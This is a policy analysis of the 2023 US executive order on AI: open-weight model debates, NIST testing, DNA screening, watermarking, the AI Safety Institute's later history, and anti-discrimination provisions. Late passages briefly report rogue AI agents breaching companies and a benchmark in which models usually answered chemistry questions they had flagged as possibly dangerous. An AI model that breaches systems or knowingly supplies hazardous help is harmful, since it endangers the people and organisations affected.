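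The firmer instructions concerned help for small companies. The Commerce Department had to give startups access to the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a chip research body. The Small Business Administration had to direct up to $2 million in prize money toward startup programs that teach AI skills. That is about a sixtieth of the likely cost of one training run at the reporting threshold, too little to fund a rival to OpenAI. In section 5.2, Biden also gave the National Science Foundation 90 days to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power, data and models for researchers.

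### Six kinds of policy that affect openness

The most careful early assessment is *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani. They reviewed recent proposals for regulating AI, including a Senate licensing plan and a position paper by open-source developers on European law, and sorted the policies into six categories.

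| Category | Effect on openness, in the authors' view | What Biden included |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing and liability | Hostile; serious liability would amount to a ban on releasing weights | Neither |
| Registration and reporting | Tolerable while every open model is far below the threshold, but a possible step toward licensing | Reports on the largest training runs |
| Defending attack surfaces, meaning the targets that a malicious user might choose | Favorable, because it doesn't depend on keeping models secret | Customer screening by sellers of synthetic DNA, AI tools to find software flaws, authentication of federal content |
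| Transparency and auditing | Favorable, but almost absent | Red-team results, which go to the government |
| Antitrust enforcement | Favorable, because it lowers barriers to entry | Section 5.3 |
| Incentives for AI development | Favorable but modest | The research pilot, more research funding, easier visas |

They counted provisions in the order from every category except the first. This overstates the order's coverage, since they also complained of a "glaring absence" of transparency rules and found only red-teaming to put in that category. The order did not require developers to disclose their training data, the labor behind it, or how people used the finished model. On the same day, the G7 countries published a voluntary code for AI developers that put at least some emphasis on transparency.

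Their relief about the first category explains most of their verdict. They doubted that licensing could work for long, because the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling, and governments would need ever more surveillance to find everyone training one. A law that held developers liable for misuse of their models, or for output without a watermark, would leave them no safe way to publish weights, because they can't control either once the weights are public.

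The third category was their alternative. They argued that malicious people already know how to make anthrax, and that controlling materials may be far easier than controlling access to AI. A company that checks who is ordering synthetic DNA provides the same protection whether the customer got advice from an open model, a closed one or a textbook. They also pointed out that automated tools for finding software flaws had historically helped defenders more than hackers, because defenders could fix the flaws before releasing the software.

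Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani thought the order was good for openness on balance, though Biden had not committed the government to keeping AI open. They would have liked a publicly funded laboratory, modeled on the European physics center CERN, to build open models that could compete with the best commercial ones, but they thought it was unlikely to be funded. They also doubted that agencies could carry out so many instructions on time. A 2020 order had only told agencies to list their own uses of AI, and three years later compliance was still poor.

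### The argument that the order entrenched large companies

Founders and investors came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the order. Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Axios (2024) that parts of it were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture", including its approach to open-source software. Regulatory capture means companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, often to keep competitors out. Suhail Doshi of Playground AI offered at least $100,000 toward any lawsuit against an agency that tried to enforce the order, and said the real question was who would own an "oligopoly of superintelligence". Jeff Garzik, an early Bitcoin developer, recalled the 1990s, when companies could export only weak encryption. He expected favored corporations to train whatever they liked while everyone else was limited to lesser models.

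On 3 November, Andreessen Horowitz posted an open letter to Biden. Its signatories included the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the game programmer John Carmack, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The Soufan Center's *Tensions Between Transparency & Security in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that they wanted Biden to reverse the parts of the order that seemed skeptical of openness. It also reports that some founders expected the paperwork to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, which could afford to deal with complex rules.

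The letter's signatories also wrongly told Biden that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, the difficulty of explaining how a model reaches its outputs, and offered this as a reason to trust open models. Carmack later said he had not proofread the letter. He and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, both conceded that the claim was false.

The error doesn't settle whether the order favored incumbents. Compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies, since a form takes about as long to fill in at a firm of ten people as at one of ten thousand. But for general-purpose models, the reporting duty applied in 2023 only to training runs that cost more than most startups would ever raise, so it fell on incumbents. A startup could much more easily have reached the lower threshold for biological models. Agustin Lebron, who commented that week, thought the order might encourage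 OpenAI's competitors, because a company that could build its system below the threshold would not have to report. Even Bindu Reddy of Abacus.AI, who called the order a "remarkable regulatory capture exercise", concluded that it was, if anything, bad for OpenAI. Outside biology, the founders' case therefore depends on what a later government might have added to the duty, which was also Andrew Ng's concern about the threshold.

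### Did the order ban open models above 10 billion parameters?

Reddy claimed that Biden was "essentially banning" fully open models with more than 10 billion parameters. She relied on the passage in section 4.2 about physical and cybersecurity measures to protect model weights. The Soufan Center also read that passage as a duty to protect the weights, which would rule out publishing them.

The passage requires a company to tell the government what measures it has taken to protect its model weights, but doesn't require it to take any. Zvi Mowshowitz, who would have welcomed a ban on publishing weights, pointed out that a developer could comply by emailing the Commerce Department to say that it had protected its weights by posting them on a file-sharing network.

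The figure of 10 billion is also wrong. A dual-use foundation model has "at least tens of billions" of parameters, which suggests a minimum of 20 billion, and it must also be capable of something seriously dangerous. At the usual six operations per parameter and token, a general-purpose model with 10 billion parameters would reach the reporting threshold after

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁵ tokens,

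more than 800 times the training data of Meta's Llama 2. No developer trained models of that size on anything close to so much text.

Despite the supposed ban, Meta published the weights of a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, forty times Reddy's limit, in July 2024, while the order was in force. Meta had trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so the computation used works out to a little over a third of the reporting threshold.

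Critics had some reason to expect restrictions later. In section 4.4, Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of regulating the "training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Publication includes the release of weights. The developer of a very large open model would also have struggled to comply with section 4.2, which required it to report who possessed the weights, because it could not have known who had downloaded them.

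### Groups that wanted more action against large firms

Groups that wanted more regulation feared concentrated power just as much. On the day of the signing, Maria Langholz of Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, praised Biden's leadership but said that technology giants were already sweeping up small innovators and would continue "in the absence of a major intervention". Common Dreams (2023) carried her statement and also quoted Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who wanted agencies and Congress to act so that a handful of corporations would not determine the country's future.

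Barry Lynn of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, was warmer. In the institute's *Statement on the Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he called the order "enormously important", mainly because it showed how much authority the government already had. He wanted officials to use that authority to require companies that control access to information and other essential services to treat everyone who depends on those services alike. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute was glad that the order listed competition alongside labor, civil rights and privacy. She thought the test would be whether it was strongly enforced, because companies were trying to set their own rules.

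The founders thought regulation would concentrate power in large firms, while these groups thought leaving those firms alone would do so. Section 5.3 was a weak response to either concern. In January 2024 the FTC opened an inquiry into investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google in OpenAI and Anthropic, the kind of partnership that Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani had suggested might draw its attention. It published a staff report a year later, in the last days of Biden's presidency, and had brought no case against those partnerships by then.

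### Why Mowshowitz feared competition

The prospect of vigorous antitrust enforcement in AI horrified Mowshowitz. If the leading developers came to believe their next models were too dangerous to build quickly, the safest course might be for all of them to slow down together, but competition law can forbid such agreements between rivals. More competitors would also mean more pressure to cut corners. Biden wrote only of "unlawful" collusion and did not say whether a safety pact between competitors would count.

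He objected to open release because he saw no meaningful way to regulate a model's applications once its weights were public. He was glad that Biden's support for open development was feeble, because he did not want open models to keep up with the best closed ones. He also found it telling that real advocates of openness had reacted calmly to the order while others saw it as tyranny.

Mowshowitz agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that the government should defend likely targets, but they disagreed about whether defense would be enough. He could not see a good outcome if malicious people had unrestricted access to the most capable models, while Narayanan and Kapoor did not believe that anyone could prevent that access. Progressive groups hoped more companies would develop frontier models, which Mowshowitz would have considered dangerous in itself.

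### What the Commerce Department concluded in 2024

NTIA asked for comments in February 2024 and received 332, according to its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*. On 30 July, NTIA (2024) advised the government to watch for risks but not to restrict the open weights of systems then available.

The NTIA asked how much danger open weights add, which is a narrower question than how dangerous AI is. The law firm Akin describes this "marginal risk analysis" in *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Under this approach, a chatbot's dangerous advice is a weak reason not to publish its weights if a person could find the same advice in a library. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology, took the main finding to be that there was too little evidence to justify restrictions.

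NTIA acknowledged that a lack of evidence did not prove open models safe. It admitted that it had "relatively little insight" into future models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). It therefore recommended that officials keep collecting and evaluating evidence, be ready to act on it, and preserve the option of restricting some classes of weights later. This was close to what Narayanan and Kapoor had hoped for, and it contradicted those who had seen the consultation as the first step toward a ban. Safety advocates got a promise of monitoring, but keeping it depended on the next president.

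### Open models in 2026

That president revoked the order six months later and told officials to undo actions under it that conflicted with his policy. The new policy favored open models. In *The State of American AI Policy*, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) celebrated a shift from executive orders that "chilled innovation" to an AI Action Plan with open source at its center, which they attributed partly to China's rapid progress. Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, while the order was in force, so any chilling effect is hard to see.

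By 2026 the dispute was mostly about Chinese models. The Commerce Department had considered blocking access to them in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026), and in July 2026 the Trump administration was reported to be reviving the idea. Four days later, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter against "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which do, signed over the weekend, and Anthropic had not signed by 27 July, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Signing a letter commits a company to little, but in 2023 the founders had expected OpenAI to want open models restricted.

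Trump's scheme for checking advanced models is easier on open developers than Biden's was. His order of June 2026 set the period of voluntary government access at 30 days before release (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, then reported that this voluntary review would leave out open models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, specified that the exemption was for models made by American companies. Biden's order contained no such exemption. For anyone who shares Mowshowitz's concerns, the scheme exempts the models that most need a government check before release, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. The details remain uncertain. In October, when the White House had still not published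 the framework, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a de facto licensing system and said it was unclear which models it covered.

Washington had not imposed a blanket ban on Chinese open models by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), which describes a mix of procurement bans, technical defenses and support for American competitors. That support has been uneven. The White House left open-weight AI off its list of 15 critical technologies in August (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*), but in September members of Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*).

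On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists Airbnb and DoorDash among the examples. The committees found that the United States lacked an open alternative with competitive price and performance. Their first recommendation was to build one, an aim close to that of the CERN-style laboratory that Narayanan and his colleagues had thought too ambitious to expect. But the committees also wanted to penalize Chinese developers who illicitly extract capabilities from American models, whereas in 2023 Narayanan and his two colleagues had listed a company's refusal to let competitors train on its model's output as a possible antitrust problem.

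Trade groups have meanwhile begun to defend open models. On 2 December 2026 the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to them, arguing that they lower the cost of AI for companies in every sector (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

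## Safety testing, biological screening and content labels

Few of the people who judged the order outright opposed its plans for testing standards, DNA screening and content labels (sections 4.1, 4.4 and 4.5), though they disagreed about open models. Federal agencies were to do most of the work, which helps explain why so many companies welcomed these plans.

### Who had to do what

In section 4.1, Biden gave NIST 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to write guidelines for developing and deploying AI safely. NIST had to extend two of its voluntary documents, on AI risk and on secure software development, to cover generative AI. It also had to start work on benchmarks (standardized tests) for abilities that could cause harm, and write red-teaming procedures for developers. The Energy Department had the same 270 days to plan tools for checking whether a model's output could assist with nuclear,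 chemical or biological threats. Biden wanted these tools to work on both existing models and the somewhat more capable ones that developers would probably build next.

| Provision | Who had to act | What private parties had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Testing guidelines (4.1) | NIST and the Energy Department | Nothing under this section, although section 4.2 required some developers to report test results |
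| DNA screening (4.4) | The White House science office, and agencies that fund life-science research | Researchers with federal money had to buy from suppliers that screen orders |
| Content labels (4.5) | The Commerce Department and OMB | Nothing |

Section 4.2 did not require any model to pass a test before release. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* said that anyone building a model significantly more powerful than GPT-4 would have to conduct red-team tests. Until NIST finished its guidance, however, the White House text covered only tests that a company "has conducted". The stricter reading has more support for the period after that, when companies had to report how their models performed in tests based on the guidance, which seems to imply that they had to run some.

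### What developers had already promised

The voluntary commitments of July 2023 covered testing, information sharing, and watermarks or other ways to show users that AI had made a piece of content. Adobe made the same commitments in September. Biden then told federal agencies to write standards for much of this work. A company that had already promised to test its models had good reason to want official guidelines, because it could use them to show that it had kept its word, and its competitors would face the same expectations. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* noted that the G7's voluntary code called for red-teaming and content authentication.

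Most of the companies' statements were very general. The day after the signing, the White House (2023) published a page of praise for the order, in which Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called it "another critical step forward". Smith mentioned the voluntary commitments but no particular provision of the order. Kent Walker of Alphabet, Google's parent company, said the company was still reviewing the order but was confident that its "long-standing AI responsibility practices" would align with the order's principles, which suggests that Google didn't expect to change much.

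Dana Rao, Adobe's general counsel, praised the White House for creating "a framework for responsible AI practices". Rao (2024) later wrote that Adobe had advised on the order. In a statement included in Fox Business' *Big tech, trade groups react to Biden's AI executive order*, Amazon supported "safe, secure, and responsible" development and promised to help its public-sector customers carry out the order. Microsoft and Google, which like Amazon sell cloud computing to federal agencies, looked forward to better government services.

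In *Thoughts on the US Executive Order* (2023), published six days after the signing, Anthropic welcomed NIST's work on evaluations and both new companion documents, and asked for more money for NIST. It argued that independent testing standards would help smaller companies compete with large ones on the same safety evaluations. The post did not mention the duty to report large training runs, the part of section 4 most likely to bind Anthropic.

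The White House page included nothing from OpenAI, Meta, Amazon or Anthropic. Amazon and Anthropic both welcomed the order elsewhere, so a company's absence from the page doesn't show that it objected or stayed silent. Membership of NetChoice doesn't reliably show a company's position either, because Meta, Google and Amazon also belonged to industry groups that welcomed the order, according to Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order, sparking agency work* (2023).

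The standards work also won approval from outside the companies that had made commitments. The US Chamber of Commerce, which had opposed making the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights binding, appreciated the plan to develop standards faster. An op-ed in DC Journal called NIST an "excellent choice" to write the red-teaming standards because it was known for working with the private sector.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

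Laboratories routinely order custom strands of DNA by mail. Most are harmless, but some code for a toxin or could make a pathogen more dangerous, and a skilled person can rebuild some viruses entirely from their genetic sequence. A supplier that screens orders compares each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and checks who the customer is.

Before the executive order, screening of synthetic DNA purchases was voluntary. The federal health department had published guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023, and most suppliers belonged to an industry consortium that had committed to screening, as CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* explains. Biden gave the White House science office 180 days to write a common framework. Agencies that fund life-science research then had another 180 days to require, as a condition of funding, that laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that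 followed the framework. CSET described this as the first federal screening requirement.

The science office published the framework for nucleic acid screening in 2024. According to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suppliers had to attest that they screened customers and sequences, reported suspicious orders to the FBI, kept records and protected stored sequences. Many of the forum's members worry about catastrophic risks, and one replied that this seemed like "really great news".

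Screening works no matter where a buyer got the advice, as Narayanan and Kapoor had argued, and this helps explain why it appealed to safety advocates. Biosecurity experts had been asking for mandatory screening for decades, and CSET was "particularly excited" to see it in the order.

The funding condition also left a gap, because it covers most biological research but not a lone attacker without a federal grant. A supplier that adopts screening to keep its university customers may well screen everyone's orders, but a determined buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't. CSET concluded that only Congress could close the gap, by making screening universal. It also warned that capable people can evade screening based on a list of dangerous sequences, and asked whether the framework would cover benchtop machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory.

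In comments that Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Reactions to the Executive Order* (2023), Katie Link of Hugging Face welcomed stronger security for buying synthetic sequences and the monitoring of AI in health care, but she feared that the order would harm open biological research. She objected to the provisions on open models and datasets, which she did not think would meaningfully strengthen defenses against biological weapons. She believed the necessary knowledge was already online.

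Link had some reason to worry about data, because Biden told agencies to review the federal datasets they held and to act on the most serious risks of weapons development. He also ordered a National Academies study of the risks of training models on government pathogen data. CSET asked whether officials would weigh the medical benefits of access to these datasets as well as the dangers.

Mowshowitz replied that the extra security was worth the time and expense, and that a project unable to afford it "was not so valuable". He also did not expect registration to matter much, and asked what harm it would do if Google had to register its next version of AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. This is a good answer for Google, but less convincing for a small laboratory that loses access to a public dataset it could not replace for any reasonable amount of money. But if laboratory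 work is the main obstacle to making a weapon, as Link argued, governments have a reason to guard the supply of materials, which strengthens the case for DNA screening.

The funding condition outlasted the order. Trump renewed it in Executive Order 14292 in May 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. The administration's AI Action Plan then called for enforcement, whereas Biden's framework had relied on suppliers' own attestations. But in October 2025, the Center (2025) was still asking the government to release an updated framework.

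Support for screening remained unusually broad. The newsletter *Five Things* (2026) reports that two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organized an open letter on the subject that year. *WIRED* called it "a rare source of agreement among libertarians, progressives, researchers and rival executives".

### Labels for AI-made content

In section 4.5 of the order, Biden gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on existing methods for labeling AI-made content, detecting it, and tracing where a file came from. The report also had to cover ways to stop models from producing sexual images of children or of real people who had not consented. The order defines a watermark as information embedded in AI output that is hard to remove and that lets someone check where the output came from, but it did not require any company to use one.

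The department then had 180 days to turn the report into guidance, and OMB had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label and authenticate what they published, which was meant to help the public recognize genuine government content. The officials who write federal purchasing rules only had to "consider" changing them. If each office had used all its time, OMB's guidance would have been due on 21 June 2025, 600 days after the signing and five months after Trump revoked the order.

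Riley McCormack, Digimarc's CEO, praised this section of the order in more detail than the large developers praised any other. His company sells watermarking technology, so it stood to gain. In *Statement from Digimarc CEO, Riley McCormack, on Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he also asked for standards for the tools, because people could not otherwise rely on them.

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who studies AI governance, was more doubtful. In Scientific American's *Biden's Executive Order on AI Is a Good Start*, he said there might be a "considerable mismatch" between what policymakers expected and what was technically feasible. His main example was watermarking, for which no established method was robust. That objection would have been serious against a law requiring watermarks, but it is weaker against section 4.5, which began with a review of what worked.

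### Testing only after training

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, shared the values behind the order but thought Biden had relied too heavily on red-teaming. In CNBC's *Biden’s AI order didn’t go far enough to address fairness* (2023), she called red-teaming a "post-hoc, hindsight approach" and compared it to whack-a-mole, because developers think of possible problems after they finish training a model and then fix those that turn out to be real. Mitchell wanted "foresight" methods such as disaggregated evaluation, which measures results separately for different groups and which developers can repeat as they add training data.

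Suppose a speech-recognition system correctly transcribes 950 of 1,000 test recordings, or 95 percent. If 900 of the speakers have one accent and 100 have another, the system might get 873 of the first group right (97 percent) but only 77 of the second (77 percent), a difference that doesn't show in the overall score. A developer who compares the two groups during training can collect more recordings of the second accent before the model is finished.

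Mitchell's criticism of section 4.1 is largely right. Biden asked NIST for guidance on "evaluating and auditing" AI, but told it to focus on capabilities that could cause harm, such as in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The section contains no specific instruction to compare results between groups of people. But the order's definition of red-teaming is broader than Mitchell's description. It includes searching for discriminatory outputs and is not limited to finished models.

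Her alternative cannot replace red-teaming, though. Developers can compare groups only if they know which groups to compare and have data about them, a difficulty Upturn had raised in August. Comparing accents also would not reveal that a chatbot gives useful advice about pathogens. Testers would have to try to get that advice from it.

### The missing duty to disclose training data

The mathematician Damek Davis pointed out that the order did not require companies to reveal what data they had trained their models on. He argued that nobody could develop safe AI without knowing this, and asked why AI safety organizations were not campaigning for it. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani made the same complaint in their wider criticism of the order's lack of transparency rules.

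Disclosure of training data could have let rights groups check whether a developer was using representative data, as they had asked. It could also have let biosecurity experts see whether a model had learned from dangerous material. But developers tend to treat their training data as a trade secret.

Mowshowitz agreed that the lack of a rule on disclosing training data was conspicuous, but in *Reactions to the Executive Order* he called this kind of transparency "a nice to have relative to other things". He also expected such a rule to infuriate people who already hated the order. His ranking makes sense if the main worry is what a very capable model might do, since a list of its training data would not reveal that. Disclosure matters more to people worried about biased hiring software, because the bias often starts in the data. The European Union's AI Act later required developers of general-purpose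 models to publish a summary of their training content.

### Whether NIST could do the work

NIST, which writes measurement standards for everything from cement to computer security, had a small AI staff. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who had worked with the administration on parts of the order, thought the agency would need to double its team of AI experts to 40. He told Roll Call (*Dueling interests ask if Biden goes too far on AI*) that NIST also did not yet have the money, about $10 million, that it needed just to set up the AI Safety Institute, which Vice President Harris had announced at the British summit.

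Ten million dollars was about 0.6 percent of the $1.65 billion Congress had given NIST for 2023, so the sum itself was not the main obstacle. Pay was harder to fix, and Kaushik saw no chance that NIST could match the salaries at AI companies. A National Academies study from February 2023 also found that NIST laboratories had unreliable electricity and poor control of temperature and humidity, and called these faults a "major threat" to the agency's work.

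Ho had the same concern about the whole government. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went to work for it, and when he examined earlier executive orders on AI, he could verify that agencies had carried out fewer than half of the required actions. Tony Samp, a former Senate aide, pointed out that only Congress, not the president, could give NIST a budget to match its new duties.

NIST met its main deadline, publishing its companion documents on generative AI and secure development on 26 July 2024, the last of the 270 days. The AI Safety Institute released guidelines on the misuse of dual-use foundation models the same day, but only as a draft. The doubts about money and staff were reasonable, but they were more accurate about how much testing NIST could do than about whether it could write guidance on time.

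### The AI Safety Institute after Biden

The AI Safety Institute survived the order's revocation, but its purpose changed. In March 2025, NIST told scientists who worked with the institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. NIST's earlier agreement with these partners had encouraged them to look for discrimination by race, gender, age and economic status. The new agreement thus omitted language about the main concerns of both rights groups and safety advocates.

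Biosecurity groups tried to protect the institute. In *Public Comment Response to RFI*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, asked the new administration to give the institute a larger role. The administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put the center into law and authorize its funding. Samp had thought this kind of support from Congress was necessary.

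The center's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Later that month, NIST announced a new evaluation platform that would grade models on its own data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported that the White House completed its voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models in August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House did not publish the framework, so outsiders could not judge the tests. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that people should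 not have to accept high-stakes AI output on "institutional faith" without evidence they could verify.

By then the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 28 October 2026, the company Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from a partnership it had announced with the government in February 2025. The test consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either good or harmful purposes, and Scale ran it on about 30 models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the models were generally right about half the time, and the best about 67 percent. Even when a model identified a question as one that might be dangerous, it usually answered.

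DualChem is close to the benchmark Biden had asked for in section 4.1, which would test for abilities that could cause harm. But a private company published it, and the center had stopped publishing its own research by early November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The center still had no permanent leader, and the fact that its staff were reporting to the White House raised concerns about its independence.

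## Discrimination in housing, hiring, credit and public benefits

By 2023 people were using software to help decide who got an apartment, a job interview, a loan or food assistance, and rights groups had spent the summer asking Biden for protection from it. He responded mainly in sections 7.2, 7.3 and 8 of the order. He covered nearly every kind of decision the groups had complained about, but in most cases he told an agency to write guidance, which explains existing law but creates no new duty.

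### What Biden ordered and what he only encouraged

As elsewhere in the order, Biden instructed cabinet departments to act but only encouraged independent regulators to do so. The table sorts these provisions by the verbs used in the text printed in the Federal Register (2023).

| Strength | Who | What | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must act | Housing and Urban Development (HUD) | Issue guidance on tenant screening and on online advertising of housing and credit | 180 days |
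| Must act | Labor | Publish guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring | 365 days |
| Must act | Agriculture | Issue guidance to the state and local offices that run its benefit programs | 180 days |
| Must act | Health and Human Services (HHS) | Publish a plan for automated systems in the benefits that states and localities run for it | 180 days |
| Must act | HHS | Set up a program to record clinical errors caused by AI, including harm through bias | 365 days |
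| Must consider | HHS | Help health providers that receive federal money to understand and obey discrimination law | 180 days |
| Encouraged to act | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Issue guidance on the same subjects as HUD | 180 days |
| Encouraged to consider | CFPB and Federal Housing Finance Agency | Require the firms they regulate to check lending and appraisal software for bias | None |

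The provision in the last row has the weakest wording but could have had the greatest effect. The Federal Housing Finance Agency supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of American mortgages. Biden encouraged its director and the director of the CFPB to "consider using their authorities, as they deem appropriate" to require bias checks "where possible". No other part of section 7.3 raises even the possibility of requiring private companies to test their software. HUD and the Labor Department had to write guidance, but landlords and employers could ignore its advice as long as they obeyed the underlying law.

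Readers could easily miss the differences in what the order required of each agency. The Center for American Progress later wrote that the order "requires" both HUD and the CFPB to issue guidance on tenant screening, but only HUD had to.

Credit got less attention than housing. In Brookings' *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?*, the economist Aaron Klein was surprised that Biden never mentioned the banking regulators. Section 8 of the order covers them only as unnamed "independent regulatory agencies" that Biden encouraged to guard against fraud, discrimination and financial instability. Critics say that FICO, the dominant credit score, already perpetuates racial bias. Klein warned that if regulators tested only newer AI scores, and set a standard that was hard to meet, lenders would keep refusing creditworthy people, disproportionately people of color.

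The instructions on public benefits were closer to what rights groups had requested. The Agriculture Department, whose programs include food stamps, had to write guidance to ensure that automated systems gave eligible people as much access as possible, identify when applicants could appeal to a human reviewer, and make it possible to audit the logic behind individual decisions. HHS's instructions were looser. Its plan had to promote measures "such as" notice to recipients, regular checks for unjust denials, and human appeals. Notice and a human alternative are both principles in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, but state offices run most of these programs, and the order only offered them advice.

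In health care, Biden told HHS to create a task force and gave it a year to write a strategic plan. The plan was to cover the use of "disaggregated data" to build and check medical software, so HHS at least had to address the comparisons between groups that Margaret Mitchell wanted.

### A tenant rejected by screening software

Suppose a woman applies for an apartment and the landlord rejects her that afternoon, after buying a report from a screening company. The company's software combined her credit history, any criminal record and an old eviction case into a recommendation to reject her.

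Rental applicants had some rights before Biden signed the 2023 executive order. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a landlord who decides against an applicant partly because of a screening report must say so and name the company that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute errors. The landlord does not have to explain how the screening software reached its recommendation.

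The Fair Housing Act prohibits housing discrimination by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. It covers intentional discrimination and policies with an unjustified discriminatory effect, which lawyers call disparate impact. Courts generally ask whether the policy hurts a protected group disproportionately, whether it serves a legitimate purpose, and whether a less discriminatory policy would serve that purpose equally well.

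For example, the software might reject 300 of every 1,000 Black applicants and 150 of every 1,000 white applicants. The landlord replies that the software predicts who will fail to pay the rent. But the landlord could lose the case if the software would predict this just as well without counting eviction cases that the tenant won, and would then reject 200 Black applicants and 140 white ones. The rejected woman has none of these figures and knows only that one landlord turned her down.

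Biden's order led to guidance that a rejected rental applicant could cite, but it did not give her the figures behind the decision, tell her that AI was involved, require the landlord to reconsider or pay her anything. The tenant-screening guidance, dated 29 April 2024, the first Monday after the order's 180-day deadline, explains how landlords and screening companies can choose tenants without discriminating (HUD, 2024). It accepts that landlords have a legitimate interest in tenants who will pay. When HUD announced the guidance on 2 May, it stressed that a landlord can't escape the Fair Housing Act by hiring a screening company or using AI (HUD, 2024).

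HUD's clarification was useful to tenants' lawyers and to landlords who wanted to avoid lawsuits, though it could help only if someone acted on it. The National Consumer Law Center's *HUD Takes Aim at Discriminatory Practices by Tenant Screening Companies* called it "desperately needed" because it dealt with criminal records, eviction records and credit history, which are common grounds for rejection.

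In 2022, the year before the order, Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts with a housing voucher, sued the screening company SafeRent after she lost an apartment because of its score. A judge approved a settlement of about $2.3 million in November 2024. SafeRent also agreed to stop scoring applicants with vouchers for five years unless outside experts validated the score. Louis and the other plaintiffs relied on the Fair Housing Act and state law, and they needed lawyers and more than two years to get the settlement approved.

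### What rights groups counted as wins

Rights groups mostly praised these provisions for treating discrimination as a central problem of AI. Maya Wiley, president of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, said in its *White House AI Executive Order Is Promising First Step* that she was "gratified" the administration had taken the groups' concerns seriously. She thought the order gave "real consideration" to the effects on communities of color, women, people with disabilities, older adults and working people. Alondra Nelson, who had led the development of the Blueprint and now advised Wiley, called the order a meaningful step but still wanted the Blueprint to become the basis of federal regulation.

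Wiley praised Biden for putting the Blueprint's principles into practice "inside the federal government", a generous response from an organization that had asked in August for a binding Blueprint. The quoted phrase describes section 10 better than it does the guidance for landlords and employers.

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law gave more specific praise, welcoming "needed guardrails" in housing, labor, health care and government benefits. Its main criticism was of the order's treatment of police. "Guardrails" is too strong a word for HUD's advice to landlords, who could ignore it. The word fits the benefits provisions somewhat better, because a federal department that funds a program has some influence over the states that run it.

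Derrick Johnson, the president of the NAACP (2023), attended the signing. He applauded the administration for working toward equitable outcomes but called the order "just the beginning". He particularly wanted its safeguards to cover voting rights, which Sections 7 and 8 do not address.

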